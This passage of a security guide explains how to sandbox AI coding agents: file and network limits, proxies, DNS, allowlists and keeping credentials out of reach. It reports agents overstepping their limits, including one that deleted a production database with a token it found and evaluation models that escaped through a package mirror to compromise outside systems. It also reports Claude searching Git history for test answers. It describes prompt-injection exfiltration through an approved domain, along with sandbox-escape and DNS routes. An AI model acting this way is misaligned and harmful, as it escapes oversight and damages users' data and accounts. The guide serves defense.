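```
default_permissions = "project-files"

[permissions.project-files]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-files.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

The profile starts from Codex's usual workspace rules, denies access to the rest of the disk, and then allows read-only access to the system paths that common tools need.

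For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives a configuration that hides the home directory and leaves the project readable:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

This has to go in the project's own settings file, because in the user's general settings the dot would refer to `~/.claude` and the project would stay hidden. Newer versions also have a setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that blocks home directories and mounted volumes without path rules.

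Hiding the home directory usually breaks something. A Rust project, for example, may need the compiler in `~/.rustup` and the programs in `~/.cargo/bin`. The operator can add both back as read-only mounts. Adding all of `~/.cargo` would be a mistake, because it may also contain a token for publishing packages.

Secrets inside the workspace need their own rules. Many projects keep passwords in a `.env` file, which the agent can read along with the rest of the project. Codex can deny access to every file that matches `**/*.env`. On Linux, it may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, to a depth that the user sets. In that case, it misses files nested more deeply and files that commands create after the search.

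Hiding `.env` also doesn't help if someone once committed it to Git, because the agent can still read old versions in `.git`. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude look through a project's Git history to find the answers to a coding test. The only reliable remedy for a password in the history is to replace it.

The sandbox's read rules may not cover the harness's built-in tools. In Claude Code, `denyRead` applies to shell commands, but the file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. A user who hides `~/.aws` from the shell also has to block the file-reading tool from accessing it, or run the whole harness inside a container or VM.

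Users should also check that the rules work. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, part of a guide to Codex, warned that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. OpenAI's documentation from July describes the read rules in detail but still labels permission profiles a beta feature. A simple test is to put a harmless file in a denied directory and ask the agent to print it with a shell command. In Claude Code, the user shouldn't type the command at the `!` prompt, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

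NVIDIA's red team recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but treats limits on writes and network traffic as mandatory. That ranking is reasonable if the network limits hold, since an agent that can't send a key anywhere does less harm by reading it. But whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider as part of the conversation, so hiding secrets from the agent is worthwhile even with the network closed.

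### Workspace files that other programs execute

The agent has to be able to write in the workspace, but the developer's editor, Git and the harness also read files there. These tools usually run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, and some of the files they read specify programs for them to run. By changing one of these files, a sandboxed command can get its own code executed outside the sandbox later.

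| File or directory | What can happen outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| `.git/hooks` | Git runs these scripts when the developer commits, merges or pushes |
| `.git/config` | Git may run a program named here during ordinary commands |
| `.vscode`, `.idea` | the editor may run tasks or tools defined here |
| `.mcp.json` | Claude Code starts the tool servers listed here |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code runs hooks, which are commands tied to events such as a new prompt |
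| `.codex/config.toml` | Codex reads its sandbox settings from here |

(MCP, in the fourth row, is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools.)

The last row is the most direct case, because a command that can edit the sandbox's settings can turn off the sandbox for the next session. *feat*, a change to Codex's code that made `.codex` read-only, includes a test in which a sandboxed shell tries to write the setting for unrestricted access into the configuration file.

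NVIDIA's team wants to block the agent from changing its configuration files, even when the user would approve the change. Only the user should edit them, by hand. For most other files outside the workspace, the team would let the user approve individual writes. The stricter rule for configuration files makes sense because one careless approval could affect every later session.

NVIDIA also includes instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`. These contain plain text, but Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` at the start of each session, so an instruction planted there is loaded again every time. The protected paths that Anthropic documents for Claude Code's sandbox do not include a project's `CLAUDE.md`. A user can add the file to `denyWrite`, but will then have to update it by hand.

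A list of protected files can't cover the project's own code, because the agent has to edit source files, tests and build scripts. The developer will probably run these files later, so OpenAI advises treating writes to build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. If the agent changes the tests and the developer then runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the changed tests run with the developer's full access. Reviewing the changes first helps, but it is more dependable to run the tests in a sandbox as well.

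Exempting a command from the sandbox creates a similar problem. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users often exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a file in the project. The agent can edit that file and then run the exempt command outside the sandbox.

Read-only mounts also don't protect against a project that already contains harmful settings when the developer downloads it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed input from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, the input was the project's settings file, so a stranger's code could run as soon as the developer started Claude Code in that folder.

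Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's configuration. The company's engineers advise other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. Claude Code also ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn off the sandbox's file restrictions.

A trust prompt still leaves a hard decision to the user, who may have downloaded the project a minute earlier. For an unfamiliar project, it's better to run the whole harness in a container or VM that holds no valuable files, so that any harmful hook runs there too.

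### Landlock and Seatbelt

Landlock, the Linux feature behind Sandlock, restricts file access without changing the directory tree. A process first specifies which kinds of access the kernel should control, such as reading, writing, creating and deleting. It then adds rules, each of which allows some of these kinds of access to a directory and everything beneath it. Once the process activates the rules, the kernel blocks any controlled access that no rule allows. Every program the process starts inherits the restriction.

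A process can activate more sets of rules later, but the kernel then allows an access only if every set grants it. So the process can tighten its limits but never loosen them. A harness that lets users change the rules during a session has to start each command in a fresh sandbox with the current rules.

Landlock's main weakness here is that its rules normally only grant access. Once a rule makes `/home/ana/app` writable, another rule can't make `/home/ana/app/.git` read-only. The launcher could instead grant write access to each of the other directories, but then the agent couldn't create a new file in the project's top-level directory. This helps explain why Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

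Landlock also leaves some operations unrestricted. In Linux 6.12, for example, it doesn't control `chmod`, so a process running under the developer's account could make private files readable by every user on the machine. The same command fails on a read-only mount. But Landlock works on systems that stop bubblewrap from starting. A launcher can use both, but it has to set up the mounts first, because a process under Landlock's file rules can't change mounts.

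macOS doesn't have mount namespaces. Its equivalent is Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks each operation against a policy. Codex supplies the policy through a command called `sandbox-exec` when it starts a program, and child processes inherit it. Unlike Landlock's rules, a Seatbelt policy can include exceptions:

```
(allow file-write*
  (require-all
    (subpath "/Users/ana/app")
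    (require-not (subpath "/Users/ana/app/.git"))))
```

This allows writing in the project except in `.git`. Apple has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated and publishes no full reference for the policy language, so a team that writes its own policies should expect some maintenance.

| | Mounts with bubblewrap | Landlock | Seatbelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Linux | Linux | macOS |
| Read-only directory inside a writable one | yes | not with ordinary rules | yes |
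| What happens to a blocked file | the launcher can remove it from view | the kernel refuses access | the system refuses access |
| What the launcher needs | a user namespace or root | a kernel with Landlock enabled | nothing extra |

### Current defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, dated 5 June 2026. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation of 21 October 2026. Without the sandbox, Claude Code asks permission before its file tools access anything outside the project, but Anthropic notes that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox for shell commands.

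The table shows what shell commands can do with the sandbox on. The Codex details come mainly from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, dated 7 June 2026, and the July document on permissions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI still described the same combination of a writable workspace and approval on request.

| | Claude Code, 21 October 2026 | Codex, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can write | the working directory, a temporary directory for the user and any directories the user adds | the workspace and temporary directories such as `/tmp` |
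| Can read | the whole computer except certain denied directories | most of the disk, unless a profile denies it |
| Protected in the project | Claude Code's settings, hooks and skills; `.mcp.json`; shell start-up files; `.gitconfig`; `.vscode`; `.idea`; `hooks` and `config` in `.git` | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |

Neither product hides credentials in the home directory by default. Anthropic's documentation from June names `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh` as readable, and the October version still has no built-in list of credential files to block.

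Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, as in a linked worktree (a second working copy of the same repository), Codex protects that directory too. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration, so the agent can commit, but it can also delete branches or rewrite history. Codex's approach is less convenient, but it protects earlier commits that the developer may later need to recover.

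Claude Code's protection has side effects. Switching to a branch that contains a different version of a protected file fails, because Git can't replace the file. The sandbox also stops commands from making the project folder look like a bare Git repository, which keeps Git's data at the top level. On Linux, it deletes any top-level directory called `objects` or `refs` that appears while a command is running, so an agent that creates an `objects` directory for a game's artwork would lose it.

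The products also behave differently when the sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true. On macOS, Codex won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. For projects without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, since the user has no commits to return to.

### Mount modes and symbolic links in Claude Cowork

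Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a VM, so it has to mount the user's folder from the host. Anthropic offers three mount modes: read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete. Read-only suits reference material, such as last year's accounts. The no-delete mode suits a folder of documents where the agent should add and edit files but never delete them. Company administrators can also restrict which folders users may mount.

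An ordinary Linux mount offers only the first two modes. The kernel lets a process delete a file if the process can write to the file's directory, so the software that shares the folder has to enforce a separate rule against deletion. Landlock can express such a rule because it treats writing and deleting as different kinds of access.

A ban on deletion doesn't protect a file's contents, since a program can overwrite the file without deleting it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents overwrote or corrupted files slightly more often than they deleted them. The ban may also break coding tools, because Git and many editors save a change by writing a new file and replacing the old one with it, which can count as a deletion.

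Whichever mode the user picks, the software has to handle symbolic links correctly. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, and the kernel normally follows it without notifying the program. Suppose a user shares `/home/ana/reports`, which contains a link called `latest` that points to `/home/ana/.ssh`. If the software checks only the text of the path, `/home/ana/reports/latest` appears to be inside the shared folder, but opening it leads to the SSH keys. Anthropic's engineers therefore stress that software must resolve links before it checks the path.

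Even then, another process may change the link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. Linux 5.6 added the `openat2` system call, which can check the path and open the file in one step. If the program passes it a starting directory and the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag, the kernel refuses any path that leads outside that directory.

Inside a mount namespace, a link can't reveal a file that the launcher has left out. In the bubblewrap example, a link to `/home/ana/.ssh` leads into the empty home directory, which has no `.ssh`. But the agent can create that link in the workspace, and a program outside the sandbox may follow it to the real directory. A backup script that follows links could copy the SSH keys into the project's backup. Programs that handle the workspace from outside need to check links too, because they resolve them on the host's filesystem.

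## Network access that is off until it is granted

Hiding files limits what an agent can disclose, and removing its network access limits where it can send what it reads. Each limit depends on the other. A command that can read an SSH key and open any connection can send the key to a stranger's server. A command that has no network access but can write anywhere on the disk can add a line to the developer's shell start-up file, and that line will run with full network access the next time the developer opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the announcement of Claude Code's sandbox, argues for restricting both for the same reason.

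Loosening one limit can therefore undo the other. Claude Code's `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` setting turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command can then widen its own access through the settings files that the sandbox normally protects. With both limits on, Claude Code can run most commands without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

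Having no network access is a workable default for much coding work, because compilers, search tools and many tests need only local files. The agent can still reach its model if the harness runs outside the sandbox.

### Removing the network

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes, firewall rules and port numbers. A new one has only a loopback interface, which connects programs on the same machine through addresses such as 127.0.0.1. In the earlier bubblewrap example, the operator would add `--unshare-net` to create one. A program that tries to contact an outside server then gets an error such as "Network is unreachable".

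The loopback interface is private too. A command can start a test server and connect to it, but can't reach a database listening on the host's loopback address. Even root inside the namespace can't link it to the host's network, because that requires privileges on the host.

An empty network namespace blocks internet traffic over every protocol. It doesn't block Unix sockets, which are file-like connection points between local programs. The bubblewrap example hides most of them with an empty `/run` and `/tmp`.

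Seccomp can also block the network. A program opens a connection by calling `socket` to create an endpoint, then `connect` to choose a destination. The first argument of `socket` is a number that identifies the kind of endpoint, so a filter can refuse internet endpoints and allow others. But the filter can't read the destination passed to `connect`, so it can't allow one server and refuse another. Codex uses both mechanisms on Linux, according to OpenAI's technical notes, *codex-linux-sandbox*.

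The operator of a VM can leave out its virtual network card. The VM's kernel then has no device for sending packets, and root inside the VM can't add one. A less strict design allows outside connections only through a proxy on the host. Docker's microVM sandboxes work this way. They block direct TCP and UDP connections to outside services and send all web traffic through the proxy.

macOS has no network namespaces, so Claude Code relies on Seatbelt there. By default, the policy refuses every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy.

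### How a permitted request gets out

A proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs. When one stands at the edge of a sandbox, it can check all egress, meaning all network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Suppose an agent in Codex's Linux sandbox uses `curl` to download a file from `static.crates.io`, which hosts Rust packages. OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*, a note on a change to Codex's code, describes the route:

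1. Codex runs a proxy on the host, normally at port 3128 of the host's loopback address. A helper program on the host creates a Unix socket and forwards anything it receives there to the proxy.
2. Codex starts the command in an empty network namespace. A second helper, inside the namespace, listens on the private loopback address and forwards traffic to the Unix socket. The environment variable `HTTPS_PROXY` tells programs to use this helper.
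3. `curl` connects to the inner helper and sends `CONNECT static.crates.io:443`, a request for a tunnel to that host and port.
4. The proxy compares the host name with its allowlist, the list of permitted destinations. It also checks that the name doesn't lead to a private address. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
5. The proxy connects to the server over the host's network. `curl` then sets up encryption with the server, and the proxy copies the encrypted data in both directions.

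Claude Code uses a similar arrangement on Linux, with a small program called socat as the relay.

The environment variable only helps programs find the proxy. If the agent deletes it, programs try to connect directly and fail, because the namespace has no other exit. Programs that never read the variable fail in the same way. In Claude Code's sandbox, plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't reach even an allowed host, and anything that isn't TCP, such as `ping`, can't leave at all.

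Anthropic suggests running such a program outside the sandbox, but that gives it the user's full access. For tests that need a database, it's safer to start a temporary database inside the sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command its own loopback address, so the same command has to start the database and run the tests.

The helpers need protection because the agent can reach them. If Codex can't find a usable proxy, it blocks the network. Once the helpers are running, a seccomp filter stops the agent's command from creating Unix sockets, which it could otherwise use to contact other services on the host. In April 2026, OpenAI also made it harder for other processes under the same account to read or change the helpers' memory.

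Codex has separate settings for network access and for the proxy, and users can easily confuse them. OpenAI documented these combinations in June 2026:

| Network access | Proxy | What a command can reach |
|---|---|---|
| off | on or off | nothing |
| on | off | any destination |
| on | on | only what the proxy's rules allow |

A user who turns on network access and forgets the proxy has removed the limit entirely. To allow only Rust packages, the user needs both parts of this configuration:

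```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "index.crates.io" = "allow", "static.crates.io" = "allow" }
```

### Writing an allowlist

The same allowlist entry can match different hosts in different products. In Codex, `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both. GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* describes a firewall in which a plain domain also covers every subdomain. Programs download Python packages from `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` but upload them to `upload.pypi.org`, so an entry for `pypi.org` also allows access to the upload server under GitHub's rule, but not in Codex.

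Access should also be limited by port. In Claude Code, an entry without a port allows every port on that host, so an entry meant for web traffic also permits SSH if the server offers it.

By default, Claude Code asks the user about hosts that aren't on the list, and the user can allow each one for the session or permanently. Repeated prompts cause the fatigue described earlier, and permanent approvals leave the list longer than the current task requires. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows every host the user hasn't denied. If `strictAllowlist` is set to true in the user's own settings, Claude Code refuses unlisted hosts in every mode.

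In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews commands together with the hosts that the agent says they need. Any approval expires when the command ends. This is closer to least privilege than a permanent allowlist entry, though the reviewing model can be wrong.

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes its network policy for its own staff's use of Codex. Codex can contact expected destinations, such as OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page, without approval. It needs approval for unfamiliar domains and can't contact `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text.

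The sandbox's network rules, like its read rules, don't cover Claude Code's built-in tools or local MCP servers. An operator can apply one policy to all of them by running the whole harness in a container or VM, but the allowlist must then include the model's provider.

### Name lookup is also a way out

A sandbox that blocks connections but answers every domain name system (DNS) lookup still lets data out. Before a program can connect to `example.com`, it has to use DNS to turn the name into a numerical address. It sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it asks a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore see the name, including any part of a password it contains, even if the program never connects to anything.

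An empty network namespace closes this route because the command can't reach a resolver and passes the host name to the proxy instead. Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after the name has passed the allowlist, so a refused name never reaches an outside resolver.

Some containers keep an ordinary network connection and use firewall rules to limit the addresses they can contact. The operator then has to restrict DNS lookups separately. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, recommends a resolver inside the sandbox that answers only for permitted domains.

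Firewall rules also go out of date, because a service can change its addresses at any time. OpenAI publishes a sample container for Codex with a firewall of this kind, but calls the firewall a starting point and tells users who depend on it to handle address changes.

An allowed domain name can still lead to the wrong machine, because whoever controls the domain chooses the address it points to. It could point to a service on the developer's own computer or, on a cloud server, to 169.254.169.254, where many cloud providers run a service that gives credentials to programs on that server. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that point only to these kinds of addresses. It still allows names that point to a company's internal network, whereas Codex blocks them by default.

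An attack called DNS rebinding can get past the address check. The domain's owner gives a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a private one when the proxy connects. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate it, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it had checked. Where hostile domains are a concern, OpenAI advises adding limits at a lower layer, such as a firewall that blocks private addresses.

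### Installing packages first, then working offline

Coding agents often need the network only to install packages. Codex cloud, which runs tasks in containers on OpenAI's servers, separates installation from the rest of the work. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a setup script runs first, with full internet access. Codex then starts the agent, by default with no internet access. It also removes any secrets the user supplied for setup.

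A developer can do the same locally. For a Rust project, `cargo vendor` downloads the dependencies into the project folder and prints the settings that make later builds use those copies. The dependencies' build scripts don't run until the agent builds the project, after the network is off. With npm, the developer can run `npm ci --ignore-scripts` while online and then `npm rebuild` in the sandbox, which runs the postponed installation scripts. The rebuild fails for packages whose scripts download another file.

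Postponing the scripts matters because a hostile package's installation script could otherwise run during setup with full internet access. It could then send out the source code and any secrets available at that point, before the network is turned off.

If the agent needs another package halfway through a task, the developer can run the setup phase again or provide a package mirror, which is a server, usually on the organization's own network, that keeps copies of public packages. With a mirror, the allowlist needs one entry for the mirror and none for public registries.

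But the mirror becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. Many mirrors need internet access because they fetch missing packages on request. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in the company's internal security evaluations in July 2026 used a permitted internal package service to reach the internet, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It's safer to copy approved packages in advance, then run the mirror without internet access and prevent agents from uploading to it.

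By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An attacker therefore can't reach the agent by changing a page just before the agent searches, and the search doesn't send a request to the attacker's site. The index can still contain hostile text, so OpenAI tells users to treat its results as untrusted.

| Part of Codex | Default, June 2026 |
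|---|---|
| Cloud setup phase | full internet access |
| Cloud agent phase | no internet access |
| Local shell commands | no network; Codex asks before running a command that needs it |
| Local proxy | off; once on, it allows no outside destination until the user adds one |
| Web search | cached; live if the user has given Codex full access |

GitHub instead leaves the network on behind a firewall by default for its Copilot cloud agent, and supplies a recommended allowlist. This saves setup work, but each user starts with access that a particular task may not need.

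### What a proxy can check

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts everything after the connection is set up. The proxy in the `curl` example reads the host name and port from the tunnel request, and after that it handles only encrypted data.

| Part of an HTTPS request | Proxy that doesn't decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Host name and port | can check | can check |
| Amount of data | can check | can check |
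| Method, such as GET to read or POST to send | can't check | can check |
| Path, such as one project's page | can't check | can check |
| Account or key | can't check | can check |

A program can also misstate the host name it wants to reach. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can sometimes ask the proxy for an allowed site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default proxy can't rule this out because it doesn't decrypt traffic.

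To decrypt a connection, the proxy has to act as the server. The operator creates a certificate authority and sets up the sandbox to trust it. The authority is a key that signs the certificates websites use to prove their identity. When `curl` connects to `static.crates.io`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name signed with this key. `curl` accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

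With this in place, the proxy can apply more specific rules. Codex has a "limited" mode that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods for reading. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that this mode turns off SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol, because the proxy can't tell whether the traffic in an encrypted tunnel only reads. Codex cloud offers the same restriction. GitHub's firewall accepts full web addresses, so an operator can allow one project's folder on a package server and exclude the rest.

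OpenAI's documentation gives an example of harm that such rules can prevent. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, and the issue contains an instruction to run a command that sends the latest commit message to an outside server with a POST request. A rule against POST would stop that command, but it wouldn't stop every leak, because a GET request can also carry data in its URL.

Decryption has costs. The proxy handles every password and message in readable form, so a flaw in it exposes more. Anyone who obtains the certificate authority's key can impersonate any website to programs that trust it, so the key has to stay outside the sandbox. Some programs also use their own list of trusted authorities and will refuse the proxy's certificates. For these reasons, it's better to decrypt only where a rule depends on the contents. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* describes this approach: the user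 chooses the hosts for which the proxy decrypts and checks requests. (The same mechanism can add a key to a request, which keeps the key out of the sandbox.)

A proxy built for one service can enforce rules that an allowlist entry such as `github.com` can't. In Claude Code on the web, for example, all Git traffic passes through a proxy that checks which repository and branch the agent is pushing to.

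### How files left through an approved domain

Anthropic learned from an outside researcher's report on Claude Cowork how little a host name check can verify. The allowlist for Cowork's VM included `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs Anthropic's own service to work.

In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, reading other files in the folder and uploading them to `api.anthropic.com` with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. An API key identifies the account behind a request, so Anthropic's service stored the files in the attacker's account, where the attacker could read them.

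Every limit had worked as designed. The agent was allowed to read the folder, since the user had shared it for that purpose, and the destination was legitimate. Only the account was wrong, and the proxy didn't check it.

Anthropic's engineers fixed this with a proxy in the VM that decrypts traffic to the company's API. Each VM receives its own session token, a temporary key, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token, rejecting even other valid keys. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

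The engineers put the check in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The attacker's key was valid, and its owner was entitled to upload files. Only the VM has the information to show that the key didn't come from the session. Like other limits set inside a VM, the check probably works only as long as the agent's code doesn't gain root there.

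Anthropic's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now describe an entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function available at that domain. For a developer writing a list, some common entries permit much more than the task requires:

| Entry | Usual purpose | What else it may permit |
|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | getting the model's replies | uploading files to any Anthropic account |
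| `github.com` | downloading source code | pushing code or posting comments from any account |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | downloading packages | publishing a package that anyone can download |
| a cloud storage domain | downloading a data set | writing to storage that a stranger owns |

The routes in the last column require a key, but the Cowork case shows that an attacker can supply one. So withholding the user's own keys from the agent doesn't block these routes.

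Preset lists carry the same risk. The "Common dependencies" list for Codex cloud has about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`, where anyone can open an account. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that researchers have demonstrated working ways to extract data through domains on this list. This preset saves users from finding the right domains by trial and error, but it includes package sources for more than a dozen programming languages when most projects use only one or two.

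Sometimes a narrower allowlist entry is enough. The Codex configuration above lists `index.crates.io` and `static.crates.io`, which serve Rust's package index and downloads, but leaves out `crates.io`, which accepts new packages. `github.com` is harder to narrow because the same host handles both downloads and uploads. If the agent only needs a few repositories, the developer can download them during setup and leave `github.com` off the list. If the agent has to push its work, a proxy that checks the repository and the account restricts access much more tightly than a host name entry does.

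## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent's credentials determine what it can do on the servers it is allowed to contact. Most API keys and access tokens are bearer secrets. As Ganesan explains in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), whoever holds one can use it from any machine, for anything it permits. Limits on the agent's own machine don't apply to these actions, because the service carries them out on its own computers.

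PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, a coding agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

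PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage custom domain names and says he didn't know it could delete anything. Railway (2026) describes the token as long-lived and covering the whole account. Crane later confirmed that the company had its data back, and Railway now lets users undo volume deletions through its API for 48 hours. Limiting where the agent could write would not have prevented the loss, because the agent only had to read one file and send one request.

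A leaked key still works after the machine's files are restored, because the service keeps its own record of which keys are valid. An attacker can use a copy until the key expires or someone revokes it, which can take a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identifies 1,748 working keys on public websites and puts the average exposure at 12 months. An operator who suspects a leak should revoke the key before repairing the machine.

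### Where keys enter unnoticed

An agent can have access to keys that nobody meant to give it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of one group of agents that found keys in shell start-up files, configuration files that every user could read, and workspace `.env` files. The table lists the most common places.

| Place | What the agent can get there | How to keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | keys set by the developer's terminal or a deployment system | start the shell with an empty environment |
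| Dotfiles such as `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.npmrc` | keys for cloud services and package registries | hide the home directory |
| Git configuration | a token in a server address in `.git/config`, or passwords in `~/.git-credentials` | remove the token from the address; hide the home directory |
| Cloud metadata service | temporary keys for the cloud account | block its addresses; give the server few permissions |
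| SSH agent's socket | logins with the user's SSH keys | don't share the socket |
| Docker's socket | control of the host | don't share the socket |

Environment variables are easy to miss because they aren't files. Every new process receives a copy of its parent's variables. If a developer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and starts the harness there, the token normally reaches the agent's shell and every build script it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) adds that these variables put many services' secrets in one place, and that a program can read them without leaving a trace of file access.

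In the earlier bubblewrap example, the operator can clear the environment and put back only what the task needs:

```
  --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin:/bin \
  --setenv HOME /home/ana \
```

The private `/proc` in that example helps too. Without it, a process could often read the environment variables of other programs running under the same account, including the harness.

Making `.git` read-only stops the agent from changing the Git configuration there, but the agent can still read any token inside. NVIDIA's team warns that if the agent can write to `~/.gitconfig`, an attacker can change the addresses in that file to redirect sensitive data.

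On a cloud server, the metadata service usually requires no password, and its keys have whatever permissions the administrator gave the server. A rule that blocks only its best-known address, 169.254.169.254, may be incomplete. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox whose proxy also blocks 169.254.170.2, 100.100.100.200 and several others, even if the user's allowlist includes them.

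An AI agent with access to a socket can use a key without having a copy of it. An SSH agent, which is not an AI agent, is a program that holds a user's private keys and signs login requests for other programs. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that processes in a sandbox can request signatures through a forwarded socket but can't copy the key. They can still log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow. Forwarding is on by default in Docker's sandboxes, although setup packages in the newest format must also request it. If the AI agent needs SSH, OpenSSH's `ssh-add -c` makes the user confirm each signature, and `ssh-add -h` limits a key to named servers.

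The Docker socket is more dangerous, because a process can use it to control the host and read every key on the disk. An agent that has to build containers should use a separate Docker service inside its own VM.

### The confused deputy

The PocketOS agent misused a token by mistake. An attacker can cause similar misuse without seeing the token by persuading the agent to use it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf.

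The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user did not.

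Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, including those added later. In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, and the compiler uses only that reference for the user's output. He calls this reference a capability, but it is different from the Linux capabilities described earlier.

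Suppose a developer gives an agent her GitHub token and asks it to answer new issues in a public project. A stranger posts an issue telling the agent to copy a file from one of the developer's private repositories into a comment. The token lets the agent read that repository, though the stranger can't. Because the token is valid, GitHub can't distinguish the stranger's request from one the developer intended. Ganesan lists a similar incident from 2025, in which a single token covered every repository the user could access.

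This problem is harder to fix in an agent than in a compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. With a model, the harness can't reliably tell whether the developer's request or the stranger's issue led to a tool call. The operator can instead limit the agent's authority before the session starts. If the agent is working on issues in one public project, the operator can give it a token that works only for that project.

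### Secret injection

As Jin, Guo and Cheung point out in *CapSeal* (2026), an agent with an ordinary key can both use it and reveal it. Secret injection lets the agent use the key while keeping it outside the sandbox. With a GitHub token in Docker's sandboxes, it works like this:

1. The developer runs `sbx secret set github --sandbox my-sandbox` on the host and enters the token. Docker normally saves it in the operating system's keychain. Without the `--sandbox` option, every sandbox could use the token.
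2. Inside the sandbox, programs see a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. Some programs won't start if they find no value at all.
3. The agent runs a command to list the project's pull requests. The command sends a request to `api.github.com` without the real token.
4. The proxy on the host decrypts the request, as described in the previous section, and checks whether its destination is one of the domains for the GitHub token.
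5. The proxy writes the real token into the `Authorization` header, the part of the request that identifies the account, and sends the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub's reply returns to the command through the proxy.

If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker gets a worthless piece of text.

The proxy must limit where it inserts the key. If it replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request, the agent could include the placeholder in a public comment, and the proxy would publish the real key. For custom secrets, Docker replaces the placeholder only in headers. Ghosh's design replaces it in only one header and only for exact host names, and blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic the proxy reads. It also removes the key from replies, in case a service repeats it.

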